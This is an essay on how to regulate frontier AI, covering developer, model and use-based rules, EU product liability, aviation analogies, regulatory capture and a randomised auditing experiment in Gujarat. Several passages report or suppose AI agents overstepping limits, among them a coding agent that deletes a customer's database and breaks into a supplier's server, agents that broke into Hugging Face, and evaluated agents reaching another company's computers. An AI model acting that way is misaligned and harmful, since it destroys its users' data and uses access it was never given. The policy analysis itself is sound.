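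One objection is that companies could divide their research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking, bankruptcy and employment law, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier. California guards against this kind of splitting by counting affiliates' revenue.

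The objection that dangerous models may come from smaller companies is harder to answer. The sample rule does not cover a developer that spends $900 million, even if it has found a cheap way to match a rival that spends $5 billion. As training becomes more efficient, more companies could be in this position. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that the biggest developers will still pose special risks and need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They mention strict controls on who may possess powerful models, but consider these a serious threat to personal liberty and prefer large investments in protecting infrastructure.

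### Product liability in the EU

Liability doesn't require legislators to predict how people will use a model, because a court looks at what happened and decides who should pay. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets no-fault liability rules for software, which apply from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

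In the directive's introductory text, the European Union makes clear that software is a product even when customers only use it over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. The company that sells the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside it. Neither can use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person. Several provisions deal with problems that AI makes worse:

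- If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can benefit from a presumption that it existed. The same applies to the causal link.
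- If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes a defect.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. Under the last one, safety regulation can strengthen liability, because a victim who shows that the company broke a rule has less to prove.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes or data used for work, and the rules "don't help companies bring suits," according to Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't create liability by themselves, although victims may have claims under other laws.

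A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Showing that the company itself didn't know about the defect isn't enough. But frontier developers produce much of the knowledge about their own models, so a court may have trouble finding anyone else who could say what testing would have revealed.

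Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). This exception should matter less for AI than for cars or machinery, because developers replace and update their models so often.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims who must prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in an episode that also covers harm during testing. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the coalition supporting the Commission's president is itself divided on the question.

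### One model in four settings

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $3 billion a year on AI research, enough to exceed every threshold discussed here. The model goes into a hiring tool, a medical assistant and an autonomous coding agent, and the developer also publishes its weights. The table shows who would be mainly responsible. It applies EU law to uses, models and liability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to the company.

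| | Use-based rule | Model-based rule | Entity-based rule | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Maker of the tool; employer | Developer, for documentation and systemic risks | Developer, but with little bearing on hiring | Nobody, for discrimination alone |
| Medical assistant | Maker of the assistant; hospital | Developer, as above | Developer, for security and monitoring | Maker; also the developer if the model was defective |
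| Coding agent | Often nobody | Developer | Developer, including for internal use | Seller, for harm to people |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever builds or runs an application | Developer, before release | Developer, for the decision to release | Company that sells a product containing them; the developer only if it supplied them commercially |

**The hiring tool.** A software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool ranks older applicants too low. The firm can compare rankings across age groups, and the employer can check whom it interviews, so they are the right parties to regulate. The developer may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring. The AI Act will require risk management, good data practices and human oversight for such tools. However, Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed these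 duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants depend mostly on ordinary discrimination and data protection law. Many victims will go unnoticed under any of the four approaches, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the tool ranked the others.

**The medical assistant.** The assistant recommends ten times the correct dose and a patient dies. Liability and use-based rules both work well in this case. The company that sold the assistant chose to offer it for medical use, and a medical regulator can judge whether its trials were adequate. The patient's family could claim compensation without proving negligence. If the model was defective, they could also claim from its developer, unless the fault lay in how the assistant's maker had designed the product. The EU's rules for medical devices already apply, but the AI Act's additional duties for AI in such products will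 not apply until August 2028.

A patient who asks a general chatbot about a dose is in a weaker position. The developer can say it never intended the chatbot for medical use, which may keep the chatbot outside the use-based rules. Liability law is broader, because courts must consider any reasonably foreseeable use and a warning does not excuse an otherwise defective product. But the directive does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product, and a developer might argue that a wrong answer is only information. Bloomberg Law cites a chatbot inducing a user to self-harm as an example of harm the rules cover, which suggests that this argument would not always succeed.

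Suppose a developer sells its model as a coding agent that works for hours without supervision. A customer asks it to fix a fault, and it deletes the customer's database and breaks into a supplier's server to find a password. Software development is not one of the AI Act's eight high-risk areas, so the Act's use-based rules mostly don't cover this case. The customer did nothing unlawful and may not have been able to predict what the agent would do. Rules that target models or developers fit better, because the developer could have tested the agent for this behaviour, limited its access and watched for warning signs.

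Liability would leave most of this loss uncompensated, because both victims are companies. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It cites JPMorgan's decision to leave an AI agent's losses with the customer. To recover the money, the two companies would have to rely on their contracts or prove negligence.

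If the same thing happened while the developer was still testing the agent, even an injured person might have no claim under the directive. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Courts may have to decide whether commercial use inside the company counts as putting an agent into service.

Suppose someone downloads a model's weights, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital. The attacker is guilty of a crime, but the police may never find them, and they probably could not pay for the damage. The developer can't recall the copies, so its last chance to control them is during testing before release. An entity-based rule would cover the developer's decision to publish the model, but not a small company that later makes it more dangerous and publishes it again. Requiring hosts to monitor for misuse would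 catch an attacker who rents the model from a cloud company, but not one who runs it on their own computers.

The directive exempts open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a product, the business is liable for defects in the software. Free software can still be commercial, so a large company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services might not qualify for the exemption. Even if the company didn't qualify, a victim of the hospital attack would have to show that the model was defective, and the directive's examples of foreseeable misuse involve careless users and children, not criminals who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

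### Matching the target to the risk

The four cases suggest choosing the target according to who can most easily see the danger and act on it. Use-based rules suit harms that people can measure only in a particular setting, such as biased hiring, unsafe medical advice and unfair refusals of credit. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that companies deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses rather than systemic risks. This division is sensible because an employer has no way to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

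Model-based rules suit capabilities that are dangerous in almost any product, defects that spread to every product built on a model, and powerful open-weight models before their release. Entity-based rules suit theft, sabotage and a company's internal use of its models, which may involve no release or customer. They would also include much of the testing that model-based rules require, so a legislator could impose both sets of duties on the largest developers and use a compute threshold to cover smaller companies with unusually powerful models.

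Liability works well for injuries to identifiable people when the seller can afford to pay, even if nobody foresaw those injuries when writing the rules. It works poorly for discrimination, for losses between businesses and for catastrophes whose damages exceed the company's assets. Regulating applications, models or developers does little about a capable model that criminals already have on their own computers. The money is better spent on fixing the systems they might attack, such as a hospital's, before they do.

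## Does the aviation comparison support regulating applications?

The comparison with aviation supports regulating AI applications, but it doesn't support leaving models unregulated. Aviation authorities judge most equipment by what it does on a particular aircraft, yet they also certify engines before anyone installs them. People have drawn opposite conclusions from aviation because they disagree about whether a model resembles the science of flight, an aircraft part or a whole aircraft.

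### LeCun, Amodei and Mukunda

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. He called rules on AI research "incredibly counterproductive" and said their supporters wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Fortune (2023) reported that he had made a similar point in June, saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe.

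LeCun returned to the comparison in May 2024, after a departing OpenAI researcher wrote about the need to control AI much smarter than people. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes his reply that researchers should first have some idea of how to build a machine that could outsmart a house cat. He added that decades of careful engineering made long-haul jets safe.

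The history supports LeCun's argument less than it seems to. Congress passed the first federal aviation safety law in 1926 to regulate the propeller aircraft that already existed. That was a year after LeCun's date and 26 years before a jet airliner carried paying passengers. The decades of engineering also included many crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air because of metal fatigue, killing 56 people, and Britain withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes how a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people, led to the law that created the FAA. AI can become safe in the same way only if its early accidents are small enough to learn from.

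LeCun's argument is about timing, so it weakens as the technology arrives. In 2023 he said that AI models could not plan or really reason, which is no longer true. Amodei writes that AI could hardly program four years ago but now does most of the programming at the leading developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had to plan and carry out an attack. LeCun may still be right that a cat, or a teenager learning to drive, needs much less practice than a machine, but a system doesn't have to learn that efficiently to break into a computer.

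His premise holds up better for AI that is much smarter than people in general, the subject of his 2024 post. Amodei partly agrees on this point. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compares current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes the FAA as a model for regulating them. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, but he would not write rules for that stage yet. Both men want rules to fit existing technology and disagree mainly about how dangerous it already is.

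Amodei wants lighter regulation downstream of the models, in the fields that AI speeds up. He worries more that regulators there will delay progress than miss important risks. This is nearly the reverse of the use-based view, although his main example is new medicines, not products such as hiring tools.

In *How to Regulate AI?*, Gautam Mukunda (2025), who teaches leadership at Yale, proposed regulating AI like airlines. He noted the fear that AI could threaten human existence, but stressed that even if it never did, badly designed AI could be very dangerous in critical applications such as self-driving cars. In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) called for an expert AI regulator protected from political pressure, and cited Boeing's lobbying for a more relaxed FAA as an example of what to avoid.

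### Is a model like aerodynamics, an engine or an aircraft?

LeCun did not spell out how aviation would justify regulating applications instead of models. The argument needs three premises:

1. Aviation law regulates aircraft in use and leaves the science of flight alone.
2. A general-purpose model is like the science of flight, or like a part that someone builds into an aircraft.
3. AI law should follow aviation law where the two cases are alike.

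If all three premises were true, the law should regulate applications and leave models alone. The premise about aviation law is only half right. The FAA does not license aerodynamics research, but it must approve an aircraft's design before any airline can use the aircraft. Whether the premise about models holds depends on which part of aviation a model is compared to.

Aerodynamics is a closer match for published research on how to design and train models than for a trained model. Anyone can study the equations for lift, and they do nothing by themselves. A trained model is a specific product that a company builds, runs and sells, and with the right tools it can act on a computer network. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to license machine-learning papers, but it is little help in deciding what to do with the finished model.

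Testing is harder to classify. A company can run an experimental engine on a ground stand without the FAA's permission, but it needs a certificate for research flights. One sensible reason is that a failure on the stand usually stays there, while an aircraft can crash into someone's house. An AI evaluation with no connection to the outside world is like a test on the ground stand. OpenAI's agents reached another company's computers during their evaluation, so that test was more like a research flight.

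If a model is like an engine, the argument for leaving models unregulated fails. The FAA tests an engine against standards for engines, then requires the aircraft manufacturer to show that the installation is safe. A similar AI law would require the developer to test the model, and the maker of each medical assistant or hiring tool to test it again in that product. Engine manufacturers must also supply instructions and operating limits, much as the EU AI Act requires developers to give information to companies that build on their models.

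A supporter of use-based rules could point to a different aircraft part, the microprocessor. The FAA does not issue type certificates for microprocessors, so the company that puts one in a flight computer must show that the computer works. Ng's electric motor is a more awkward example for that argument. A motor in a blender needs no FAA approval, but if it drives an aircraft's propeller, the FAA treats it as an engine. In 2021 the agency issued special conditions for electric engines made by magniX.

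Aviation law treats parts differently depending on what could happen if they failed. Whether a model is more like an engine or a microprocessor depends on whether it brings serious dangers into most of the products that contain it. The two sides already disagreed about that, so the comparison can't settle their dispute.

Amodei's comparison of a model to a whole aircraft works best for an autonomous agent that the developer sells directly, because no other company builds the product that reaches the public. It works worst for a model inside a tool that another company designed. Even if a model is like a whole aircraft, there is still much for application rules to cover. A certified aircraft can't carry paying passengers until the FAA has approved the airline and its pilots, and some routes need further approval.

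### Where AI differs from aircraft

The differences between aircraft and frontier models do not all favour the same side.

| | Aircraft | Frontier models | Mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Engineers can calculate the load on a wing | Nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from its weights | Use-based rules |
| Failure rates | Parts tests and long service records | No record of catastrophes to count | Use-based rules |
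| Purpose | Specified kinds of flight | Almost any task | Use-based rules |
| Updates | Slow; design changes need approval | Frequent | Rules on the company |
| Hostile users | Rare; airports screen passengers | Common and often anonymous | Model-based rules |
| Copies | Each one needs a factory and has a registered owner | Anyone can copy published weights | Model-based rules |
| People at risk | Mostly those on board | Often people who never used the model | Model-based rules |

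Without a theory of how AI models behave, it is hard to certify a model as safe in general. But an aviation regulator refuses equipment when the manufacturer can't show that it is safe, so this difficulty alone doesn't justify allowing a model's release. The lack of a theory supports regulating applications instead of models only if regulators have to prove that a model is unsafe, rather than developers having to prove that it is safe.

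Failure rates are hard to measure even for ordinary mistakes. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests chosen at random from real use, and none produces a dangerous answer. They can be 95% confident that the true rate of such answers is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers make a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 300,000 dangerous answers daily. An employer can measure a hiring tool's errors much more easily, because the tool does one job and the employer knows what a mistake looks like.

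Stoica emphasises the difference in purpose between aircraft and AI. He thinks lawmakers have borrowed the habit of one-time certification from consumer goods, and proposes an "AI Safety Management System" based on continuous evaluation. Aviation already has safety management systems, but the FAA requires them in addition to certificates. In an interview with AEI, Bronwyn Howell goes further and doubts that an engineering approach to product safety suits AI at all. She suggests looking at how communities govern shared resources, such as fisheries, but this would be hard to apply to a model that one company owns.

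Frequent updates make it impractical to approve every version of a model or of an application built on one. A regulator might approve a medical assistant in March and find that it runs on a different model by June. Rules about how a company tests and monitors its changes would work better than approving either the model or the assistant.

Aviation has some experience with hostile users. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FAA made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors, and the government also changed airport screening rather than relying on punishing hijackers. The AI equivalent would be to build some protection into the model and some into the services that run it.

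Copying matters most when something goes wrong. In 2019 the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States because it knew which airlines had them. No authority can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a rule that applies before release may be the only kind that works. Aircraft passengers can also protect themselves to some extent. Mukunda mentions that travel sites let customers avoid Boeing aircraft after the MAX crashes. A hospital has no similar way to avoid an AI model that criminals use to attack it.

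The differences that support use-based rules mostly make tests before release less reliable, while those that support model-based rules make mistakes harder to correct after release. Both problems can affect the same model, so counting the differences on each side doesn't settle the question. For a powerful open-weight model, a regulator may have to rely on a poor test because there will be no later chance to act.

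### AI inside aircraft

When the FAA regulates software on board an aircraft, it is regulating an application. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, extends to AI the agency's practice of requiring more evidence where a failure would be more serious. A company that wants to add AI to an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must have the aircraft certified again. The designer stays responsible for the system, and the agency avoids calling AI a "copilot" because the term could confuse people about who is accountable.

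The FAA distinguishes between two kinds of AI:

- **Learned AI** is fixed after training. The manufacturer can test it before use and may later train a better version on flight data, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again.
- **Learning AI** keeps changing while it operates. Nobody can test every version in advance, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research problem and a lower priority.

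Most released frontier models are closer to learned AI, because their weights stay fixed between updates. But a chatbot can remember past conversations or gain new tools, so its behaviour may change even while its weights stay the same. The FAA's distinction would need some adjustment to apply to such products.

Machine-learning software does not fit the usual methods for checking aircraft software, partly because engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights to written requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe another mismatch in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testers of ordinary software check that their tests have run every part of the code. In a neural network, a single input can activate every part, so one test could reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about the network.

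Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, also describe how the FAA handled an early case, a small neural network that Collins built to recommend a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function partly because the pilot can ignore the advice, so a mistake would do little harm. The software therefore needed only Level D assurance, the lowest level that has any objectives. Collins still had to describe the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. It did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger system.

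Regulators are much more cautious about functions that could cause a crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would not at first accept machine learning in items that need Level A or B assurance. An international standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324, was due in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only Levels C and D, and only fixed models trained on labelled examples. FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), published in July, covers research on assuring a Level A system that helps align an aircraft with the runway, but it does not approve the system.

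Even within aviation, American and European regulators disagree about whether to begin with the technology or its uses. The FAA works from individual projects towards general guidance. EASA proposed general AI standards in November 2025 and plans a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

Companies also have a large role in writing the standard. Employees of Airbus and Thales chair the working group behind ED-324, which creates a risk of information capture, although regulators take part too. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how companies develop a model and not enough on how the finished model performs.

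The use of AI on aircraft provides a good argument for regulating applications. The FAA can require much less evidence for a system that advises on altitude than for one that controls the aircraft, even if both use similar neural networks. Corrigan and colleagues add that it is probably easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it.

But the FAA also examines the model itself, asking about its training data and requiring new checks whenever it changes. A manufacturer that wanted to put a frontier model in the cockpit would need this information from the developer, which might refuse. The FAA could then keep the model off the aircraft, but it would have no power over the same model when someone used it to attack an airport's computers. Corrigan and colleagues accept that some general-purpose chatbots may not fit neatly under any existing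 agency.

### What follows from the comparison

Aviation shows that a government can regulate both a technology's parts and its uses, and that strict product rules can leave basic research free. The case for exempting models entirely therefore needs a different argument, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The FAA also still checks a lot after it has approved a design, which counts against relying on a single approval for each model.

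The safety record of aircraft can't show whether frontier models are dangerous enough to need approval, or whether anyone can test them well enough. Aviation's cautious default is also easier to accept than a similar default for AI would be, because airlines can keep flying with conventional software while engineers work out how to certify neural networks for critical functions. If a government held back a frontier model until its developer could prove it safe, people might wait years for its benefits, and a foreign developer might release something similar in the meantime.

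Some of aviation's methods can be applied to AI no matter what a model resembles. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* uses aviation's accident investigations as a model for driverless cars. MIT's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes a proposal to encourage reports of unsafe medical AI through limited immunity, like the protection pilots already have. Both ideas deal with applications, but a developer could report a model's dangerous behaviour during testing in the same way.

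## Which rules are hardest to capture?

Companies can capture any kind of AI rule, though the method varies. Rules on models or developers put a few large companies in regular contact with one regulator, which is the setting where cosy relationships develop most easily. Rules on applications divide the decisions among many regulators, most of which know little about the models. Under either approach, a lot depends on who checks the companies' claims. The best evidence on this is a randomised experiment in India, where pollution auditors filed far fewer false reports once factories could no longer choose and pay them.

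### The four targets compared

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a standard work on how regulators deal with companies, draws on an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they regulated few companies or a single industry, if the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, or if many inspectors had worked in the industry.

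Frequent contact between a regulator and a company could be a sign of capture or of healthy cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite treat regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a company can comply or evade and a regulator can persuade or punish. If the two meet only once, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. If they expect to meet again, each has a reason to cooperate now, because the other can retaliate later. But repeated meetings also let an official and a company find out whether they can trust each other with a corrupt bargain.

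| Target | Companies regulated | Who holds the information | Who writes the standard | Whom a company must influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Thousands of product makers and deployers | Deployers know the setting, developers know the model | Sector regulators and standards bodies | Many agencies |
| Models | Developers above the threshold | Developers | Legislators set the threshold; an agency or the developers choose the tests | Usually one agency |
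| Developers | Perhaps five to ten in the United States | Developers | Often the developer, in its own safety framework | Usually one agency |
| Liability | Anyone who causes a covered injury | The defendant, until a court orders disclosure | Courts, case by case | Many courts, or one legislature |

Rules on models and developers therefore come closest to the conditions in the Australian study. Ball, who would rather regulate companies than models, calls the risk of capture a crucial problem for that approach. One advantage of a single regulator is that journalists, rivals and campaigners know which agency to watch.

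Dividing the work among sector regulators changes how regulation fails more than how much of it fails. Suppose companies have a 20% chance of capturing any given agency. With a single AI regulator, the whole system has a 20% chance of failing. With ten independent sector regulators, the chance that all of them fail is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one fails is 89%. Dividing the work suits hiring tools, because a weak employment regulator does not make medical AI less safe. It is a poor fit for a model that can help with cyberattacks, if attackers can get it through whichever sector has the weakest rules. In practice, the ten chances are also not independent, since one White House or trade association can pressure all the agencies at once.

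Application rules also bring in new lobbyists. Hospitals, banks and employers want lighter duties, and they have dealt with their regulators for decades. Ball expects doctors and lawyers to lobby a central AI regulator, but they might have even more influence over state licensing boards, where members of the profession often hold most of the seats.

Developers still benefit from lobbying when the rules cover applications rather than models. One expert told Wei and colleagues that capture could mean shifting requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. The regulator would still depend on the developer for information, but a question about a hospital's AI medical assistant would have to go through the hospital and then its software company before reaching the developer.

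Courts are harder to capture, because a company can't build a lasting relationship with judges and juries who change from case to case. But most injury cases, as Ball points out, are dismissed or settled, so few produce public findings or guidance for later courts. Companies can also ask legislatures to limit their liability, and one statute can weaken thousands of future lawsuits. Since the 1980s many American states have capped some kinds of damages and given defences to companies that met federal standards. Ball thinks these reforms mostly improved a system that had left makers of vaccines and aircraft struggling to find insurance.

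### Safeguards inside government

A regulator with its own engineers can repeat a developer's test and notice what the developer left out. The Roosevelt Institute (2016) describes officials' growing reliance on industry for data and information as a weakness that interest groups can exploit, and the FAA's misunderstanding of Boeing's flight-control software is a clear example. Hiring such engineers is difficult but possible. Ball, who is sceptical of government AI regulators, reports that the British and American AI safety institutes have by most accounts recruited able people despite fixed pay scales and slow procedures. A hundred specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $40 million a year, a small sum for a frontier developer but a large one for a new agency. Many of the best candidates will also come from the developers and may share their assumptions.

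Those engineers need a budget that companies can't threaten. Funding the regulator through company fees is risky if the companies also negotiate its goals, as drug companies do. Funding it through taxes is risky because lobbyists can ask legislators to underfund it. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, but Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and the bureau still uses outdated computer systems. Legislators could instead set a levy at a fixed percentage of each developer's revenue. There would then be nothing to negotiate each year, but the regulator would have a financial interest in the industry's growth.

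Limits on moving between regulator and industry reduce officials' temptation to go easy on a future employer. There is good evidence of that temptation at the US patent office, where Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them (*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, 2018). But a long ban on taking industry jobs would deter many of the engineers an AI regulator needs. A one-year ban, with full pay during that year, would deter fewer of them, at some expense to taxpayers.

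Keeping regulators at a distance from industry also has drawbacks. Reiss (2012), writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, argues that companies can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that researchers should find out when close relationships serve the public instead of condemning them all as capture. Rotating inspectors regularly is a traditional compromise. It makes corrupt bargains harder to sustain, but a new inspector may need months to understand a developer's systems.

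Publishing officials' contacts with companies and the companies' written requests helps mainly by making capture easier to detect. Detection is nearly impossible when the process is secret, as with the federal testing framework. Companies may respond by putting less in writing or by having a trade association speak for them. Some submissions will also contain trade secrets or details that could help an attacker, so an agency would have to redact parts of them, and companies would push it to redact more.

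Expiry dates are a riskier safeguard. A rule that lapses unless legislators renew it can't protect incumbents for decades through inertia, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's controls did, and compute thresholds in particular need regular review. But an expiry date helps anyone who wants no rule, because they only have to block the renewal. Each renewal also gives companies another chance to bargain, as with the drug fees. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting exemptions expire but not duties. Companies would then have to argue publicly to keep their exemptions.

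A separate incident investigator, like the NTSB in aviation, spares the regulator from judging its own decisions. An AI investigator would need a legal right to a developer's logs and to the exact version of the model involved, since a company can delete logs and replace a model within days. The investigator's main limitation is that it starts work after the harm. If it can only recommend changes, the regulator may also ignore them.

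### A formal role for public-interest groups

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite first proposed countering capture by adding a public-interest group to the dealings between regulator and company. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. It could therefore act against a company that broke the rules, or embarrass a regulator that let it do so. In workplace health and safety, for example, a trade union could take this role.

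A company could try to capture the group as well. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose competition, both between groups that want the role and between candidates to represent each group. Even the possibility of a newcomer may help. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer organisations could afford to send people to only about 50 committees on technical standards at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, which showed the committee that it might still join.

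The third party can be a business instead of a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend a consumer law on car quality because they buy so many cars. Hospitals that buy AI medical assistants or insurers that cover losses from cyberattacks would have the motive and some of the expertise to defend AI rules in the same way.

The evidence for tripartism is thin, and Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* says they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. An AI regulator can't safely share everything it knows about tests for biological weapons, so an interest group's representative would need a security clearance and could tell its members very little. It is also unclear which group should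 have the seat, since a group concerned with catastrophic risk would press for different things than one concerned with discrimination. The right to sue is the easiest part of tripartism to adopt because the government wouldn't have to choose a single representative, but it would invite some weak lawsuits.

### The auditing experiment in Gujarat

Most of these safeguards are supported only by case studies or theory, but there is experimental evidence for auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor.

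Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a state certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

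The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
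- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more, up to about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of those factories, so they could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

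Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. The results were especially bad for particulates, a type of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The likelier explanation is that auditors made the numbers up, because the engineers' readings did not cluster there. The engineers' readings probably would have done so if factories had been aiming for the limit, or if industry had persuaded the state to set it where factories could just meet it.

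Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest at the factories that had not chosen them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the experiment.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports probably changed the worst polluters' behaviour most because the regulator was far more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

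Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions. They tested the four changes as a package, so the study doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Some reports were still false, and two years may have been too short for auditors and the checking engineers to start colluding.

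Mongabay India (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the study. India's national rules on environmental audits, adopted in 2025, also allow random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, which warns that governments must design independence into such a system rather than assume it.

### Who should choose AI evaluators?

Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat, and rating agencies had a similar one before the 2008 financial crisis. AI auditors will be fewer and better known than Gujarat's, so they may care more about their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation is a stronger incentive in a market with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without oversight. California will soon designate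 and supervise organisations that verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. This could keep out unqualified evaluators, but developers could still pick the most lenient approved evaluator if the choice is left to them.

Illinois has about a year to change its law so that the state assigns the auditors. In a Gujarat-style system for AI, developers could pay into a common fund, and an agency would assign each of them an evaluator at random from a qualified list. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. If each audit cost $2 million and the repeated tests added $400,000 per developer, an equal levy would be $2.4 million each. That is about 0.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that earns $50 billion. A levy proportional to revenue would be fairer to the smaller company.

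Developers can influence their evaluators through access as well as payment. Even an evaluator that takes no payment, such as METR, can lose access to the model after an unwelcome report. In Gujarat, the factories could not dismiss their auditors. An assigned AI evaluator would need similar protection, with a legal right of access to the model, the relevant staff and the test records throughout the audit.

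AI is also harder to audit than waste water. Gujarat's engineers could measure the same chemical at the same pipe with standard equipment. If the developer keeps the same version of a model available, a second team of evaluators can check whether it still breaks into a test network. They can't check in the same way whether the first team was right to call the remaining risk acceptable. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore depend only on results that another team can reproduce. If they also rewarded agreement on matters of judgement, evaluators would learn to give the expected answer.

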